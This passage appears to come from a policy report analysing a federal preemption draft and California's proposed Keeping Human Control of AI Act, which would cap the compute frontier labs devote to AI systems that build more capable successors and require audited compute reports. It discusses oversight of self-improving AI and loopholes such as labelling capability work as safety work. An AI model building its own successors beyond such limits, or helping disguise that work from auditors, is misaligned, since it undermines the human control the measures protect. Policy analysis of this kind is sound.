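Representative Jay Obernolte released a bipartisan discussion draft of a federal framework and asked for comments before formally introducing it, Gizmodo reports. The draft would restrict state regulation of AI. If Congress overrode the state laws without adopting strong duties of its own, where California draws its line would matter much less.

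### California's proposal to limit self-improvement

California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would regulate both how companies divide their computing power and how much they use to train a model. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The legislature has not yet considered it.

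The bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they use for reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the figures. The bill would also limit the share of computing power that these developers can devote to AI systems that build more capable successors, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Before imposing restrictions, the office would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options.

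Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them. If it uses SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, the number of companies covered could grow well past five as more pass 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. If it covers only the fastest five, the state will need a way to measure speed, and the sixth company will have no limits even if it is only a month behind.

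This bill would fill two gaps in SB 53. Independent evaluators would check the compute figures, and the limits would apply while a company was using a model internally, a stage for which SB 53 requires only confidential summaries. But the new figures would be harder to agree on than total training compute. If C's engineers use a model to find errors in their training software, the work might make the next model both safer and more capable, and C would have a reason to report it as safety work.

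A limit on the *share* of computing power also favors large companies. Under a 20% limit, a company that uses 10^28 operations a year could use 2×10^27 of them to build a successor, while a company that uses a tenth as many could use only 2×10^26. Both would comply, although the larger company could do ten times as much of the work that worries the bill's supporters.
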